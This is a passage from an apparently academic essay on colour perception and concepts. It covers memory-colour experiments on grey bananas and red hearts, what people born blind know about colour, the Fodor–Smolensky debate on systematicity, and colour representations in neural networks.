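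The shifts averaged 8.23% of the distance between grey and the fruit's typical colour, ranging from 4% to 13% across fruits. On average, each of the 14 people shifted the fruit away from its typical colour. Hansen and colleagues estimate that the shifts were three to five times the smallest difference people can detect.

Witzel (2016) developed a simpler online test in *An Easy Way to Show Memory Color Effects*. People saw a grey banana beside a slightly bluish one and were asked to choose the grey one. They tended to choose the bluish banana, but had no such tendency with discs in the same two colours.

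In *Finding the "odd one out"*, Valenti and Firestone (2019) object that these tests may measure judgement rather than appearance. People accept a range of shades as grey, and someone who wants to remove every trace of yellow from a banana may go too far towards blue. They also argue that an effect this large should be obvious to anyone who looks at a grey banana.

They replaced the question about grey with a task in which people picked the odd colour out of three pictures: a grey disc, a bluish disc and a bluish banana. Both bluish pictures were in the shade that people had accepted as grey for a banana. If the banana looked grey, it would match the grey disc, and the bluish disc would stand out. But of the 148 people who answered consistently, 68.9% picked the grey disc and only 1.4% picked the bluish disc. The rest picked the banana, perhaps because of its shape. The results were similar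 when people also had to remember where the bananas had been, which made sure that they noticed what the objects were.

This is good evidence against an effect as large as the earlier studies reported, but the test could have missed a smaller one. If knowledge removed a quarter of the banana's apparent blue, the banana would still look closer to the bluish disc than to the grey one, and people would still pick the grey disc.

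Valenti and Firestone also revisited an experiment from 1965 in which people judged hearts to be redder than other shapes of the same colour. They asked 363 people to adjust the colour of a background until it matched an orange-red shape in front of it. The shape and the background could each be a heart or a rectangle. The table shows how much redder the chosen colour was than the correct one, in degrees of the hue circle.

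| Shape | Background | Shift towards red |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Rectangle | 1.39° |
| Heart | Rectangle | 2.84° |
| Heart | Heart | 2.41° |
| Rectangle | Heart | 2.32° |

The first two rows match the old result. But if hearts look redder than they are, a heart-shaped background should look redder too. With a heart on a heart, the two effects should cancel out and give a shift of about 1.39°. With a rectangle on a heart, people should need less red than that, because the background would already look too red. Instead, both shifts were larger. People seem to have chosen a redder colour whenever they saw a heart, which points to a bias in their answers.

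Witzel, Olkkonen and Gegenfurtner (2016), in *Memory colours affect colour appearance*, had already defended the view that knowledge changes appearance, using a model in which the brain averages what it senses with what it expects:

perceived colour = *k* × typical colour + (1 − *k*) × sensed colour

The weight *k* is *s*²/(*s*² + *p*²), where *s*² is the variance of the sensory signal and *p*² is the variance of the expectation. If *s*² is 1 and *p*² is 11.5, *k* is 0.08, so a grey banana would look 8% as yellow as a normal one. If more noise in the sensory signal raised *s*² to 3, it would look 21% as yellow.

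In *Enhanced memory colour in peripheral vision*, Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani (2026) tested this prediction by asking twelve people to adjust six fruits and vegetables to grey. The objects appeared either in the centre of people's vision or 10 degrees to the side, where colour vision is worse. When the objects were off to the side, participants shifted them away from their typical colours, as the model predicts. In central vision the average effect was around zero or negative, so the study didn't reproduce the original finding. Metzger and colleagues think noisier measurements may have hidden a small effect.

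In an online experiment, 20 people saw a grey banana in the centre and another banana to the side for a fifth of a second, then chose which was greyer. They were most likely to choose the banana at the side when it was bluish. Its shift from grey was about 9% of the distance between grey and the banana's normal yellow, compared with almost no shift for a disc.

These results fit the averaging model, but Valenti and Firestone's explanation predicts much the same results. If people find colours harder to tell apart in peripheral vision, they will accept a wider range of shades as grey, so anyone trying to avoid yellow can go further towards blue. Running the comparison between discs and bananas in peripheral vision could distinguish between the two explanations, because nobody would have to decide what counts as grey.

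Cutler, Rivest and Cavanagh (2024), in *The role of memory color in visual attention*, likewise note that most evidence for the effect comes from subjective reports. The evidence that knowledge of an object affects people's colour judgements is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes what they see. Even a real change in appearance could be additive, with a banana contributing the same small amount of yellow whatever its actual colour. Testing this would require bananas in many colours, but most of these experiments used shades near grey.

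### What people born blind know about red

People who have never seen colours can still learn a lot about them. The US National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021) traces to Locke the view that a blind person could learn that tomatoes are red only as an arbitrary fact. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested this in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021) by asking sighted people and people born blind how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought that two bananas probably would, and gave similar reasons.

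Blind and sighted people agreed less about the colours of particular objects. This fits *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019), which argues that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, because those who can see already know. Blind people may therefore understand why members of a species usually share a colour without knowing what the colour is.

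The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts reports that many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people who lost their sight early judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

Much of this knowledge could come from language. In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, Van Paridon and Lupyan reanalysed data from 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people, who had rated nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. The two groups' average ratings were very similar, although blind people agreed less with one another than sighted people did.

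To find out whether texts contain these associations, van Paridon and Lupyan used a program that turns each word into a vector based on the words that occur near it in fiction. For the scale from cold to hot, they subtracted the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" and measured how closely each colour's vector pointed in the resulting direction. These values predicted the ratings of both sighted people (standardised effect 0.40) and blind people (0.33). The effects are only moderate, so other influences must also matter.

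They then removed sentences from the texts and retrained the program. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, such as "red" and "hot", made no meaningful difference. But the predictions became much worse when they removed the sentences containing words that people think of as linking the two, such as "ice" for blue and cold. The program had therefore learned most of the associations indirectly, from words that occur with both. Blind people may learn them in a similar way, but the experiment shows only that the information is available in texts.

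A person can know many of red's relations to other colours and to objects without being able to recognise red. Someone born blind can say that red is close to orange, but can't use this to pick out a red car. Conversely, an image classifier's activations can separate red cars from green ones even if it has learned nothing about why fire engines are red or why stop signs all look alike.

### Coffee with and without a cup

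Philosophers and cognitive scientists have also argued about whether a concept in a neural network can stay the same in different contexts. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this basic feature of thought systematicity, and explained it by saying that both thoughts have the same parts in a different order.

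Paul Smolensky replied in *The Constituent Structure of Connectionist Mental States* with the example of a cup of coffee. He imagined a network whose units stand for small properties of a scene. In a simplified version with four units, the patterns might be:

| Unit | Cup with coffee | Empty cup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
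| Handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as it occurs in a cup, which includes brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee would leave a different pattern, such as one for dry granules. Smolensky concluded that the network represents coffee with a family of similar patterns that vary with the context, rather than with a single pattern.

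In his coffee example, Smolensky is therefore claiming that concepts have interactive codes, though he invented the units rather than taking them from a trained network.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered him in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). Their objection to the coffee example runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain systematicity, a theory has to show why someone who can think one thought can also think related ones.
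2. Shared parts explain this if each part stays the same from one thought to the next.
3. In Smolensky's network, the pattern for coffee in a cup isn't part of the representation of coffee in a can.
4. Being able to represent one therefore gives no reason to expect that the network can represent the other.

Applied to colour, the argument is that a network that represents red differently for different objects can't explain why anyone who can think of a red car and a blue cup can also think of a blue car and a red cup.

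Smolensky also proposed a method that leaves the parts unchanged. It gives each thing and each role, such as lover or loved one, its own vector, multiplies each thing's vector by its role's vector, and adds the results. Fodor and McLaughlin replied that the network then contains only the total. They argued that a mathematician can find the parts in the total, but that the parts can't cause anything because they aren't present in the network. They considered this worse than a written sentence, which can't exist without its words.

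Steering experiments make this reply hard to accept in general. When Savietto and colleagues replaced the red component of a vector with a blue one, vision-language models usually changed their answer from red to blue. Changing the component had this predictable effect even though no single unit contained it. Later layers can respond to a direction in the whole vector just as they can to a single unit.

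The objection to Smolensky's coffee is stronger, but it depends on the assumption that a part either stays exactly the same or is no use for explaining related thoughts. The concept of red could have a large part that is shared across objects and a smaller part that varies with the object. Even the variable part could follow a rule, as it did in the small transformers that Uselis and colleagues trained. The objection is stronger against CLIP, where the interactions didn't follow such a rule.

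Fodor and McLaughlin also set a higher standard, that a theory of thought should explain why people are always systematic, not just show that some networks can be. The small transformers also fall short of this standard, because they recognised new combinations only after training on enough others.

### Naming red on a new object

People can usually name the colour of an object they have never seen. They can also learn a new colour word, such as "teal", from a few samples and apply it to cars and curtains. These abilities, like the transfer from bananas to socks, suggest that much of the code people use for naming colours is shared across objects.

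People's visual system could still use interactive coding, since readouts could identify hue from macaque neurons that mostly showed an interaction. People have also had years of practice naming colours on all kinds of things, which could hide an interaction, whereas researchers often train a readout on only a few thousand pictures of a few objects.

A fairer comparison would teach people and a classifier's readout an unfamiliar colour category on a single object, then test them on others. The category should cut across the usual colour names, so that people couldn't rely on words they know. If people applied it correctly to new objects after a few examples and the readout didn't, this would be good evidence that their colour codes differ. Sun's test on left-out shapes came close to the network half of this experiment, and his maps carried over to new shapes better in a middle layer than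 in a deep one. The result for classifiers may therefore depend on which layer the readout uses.
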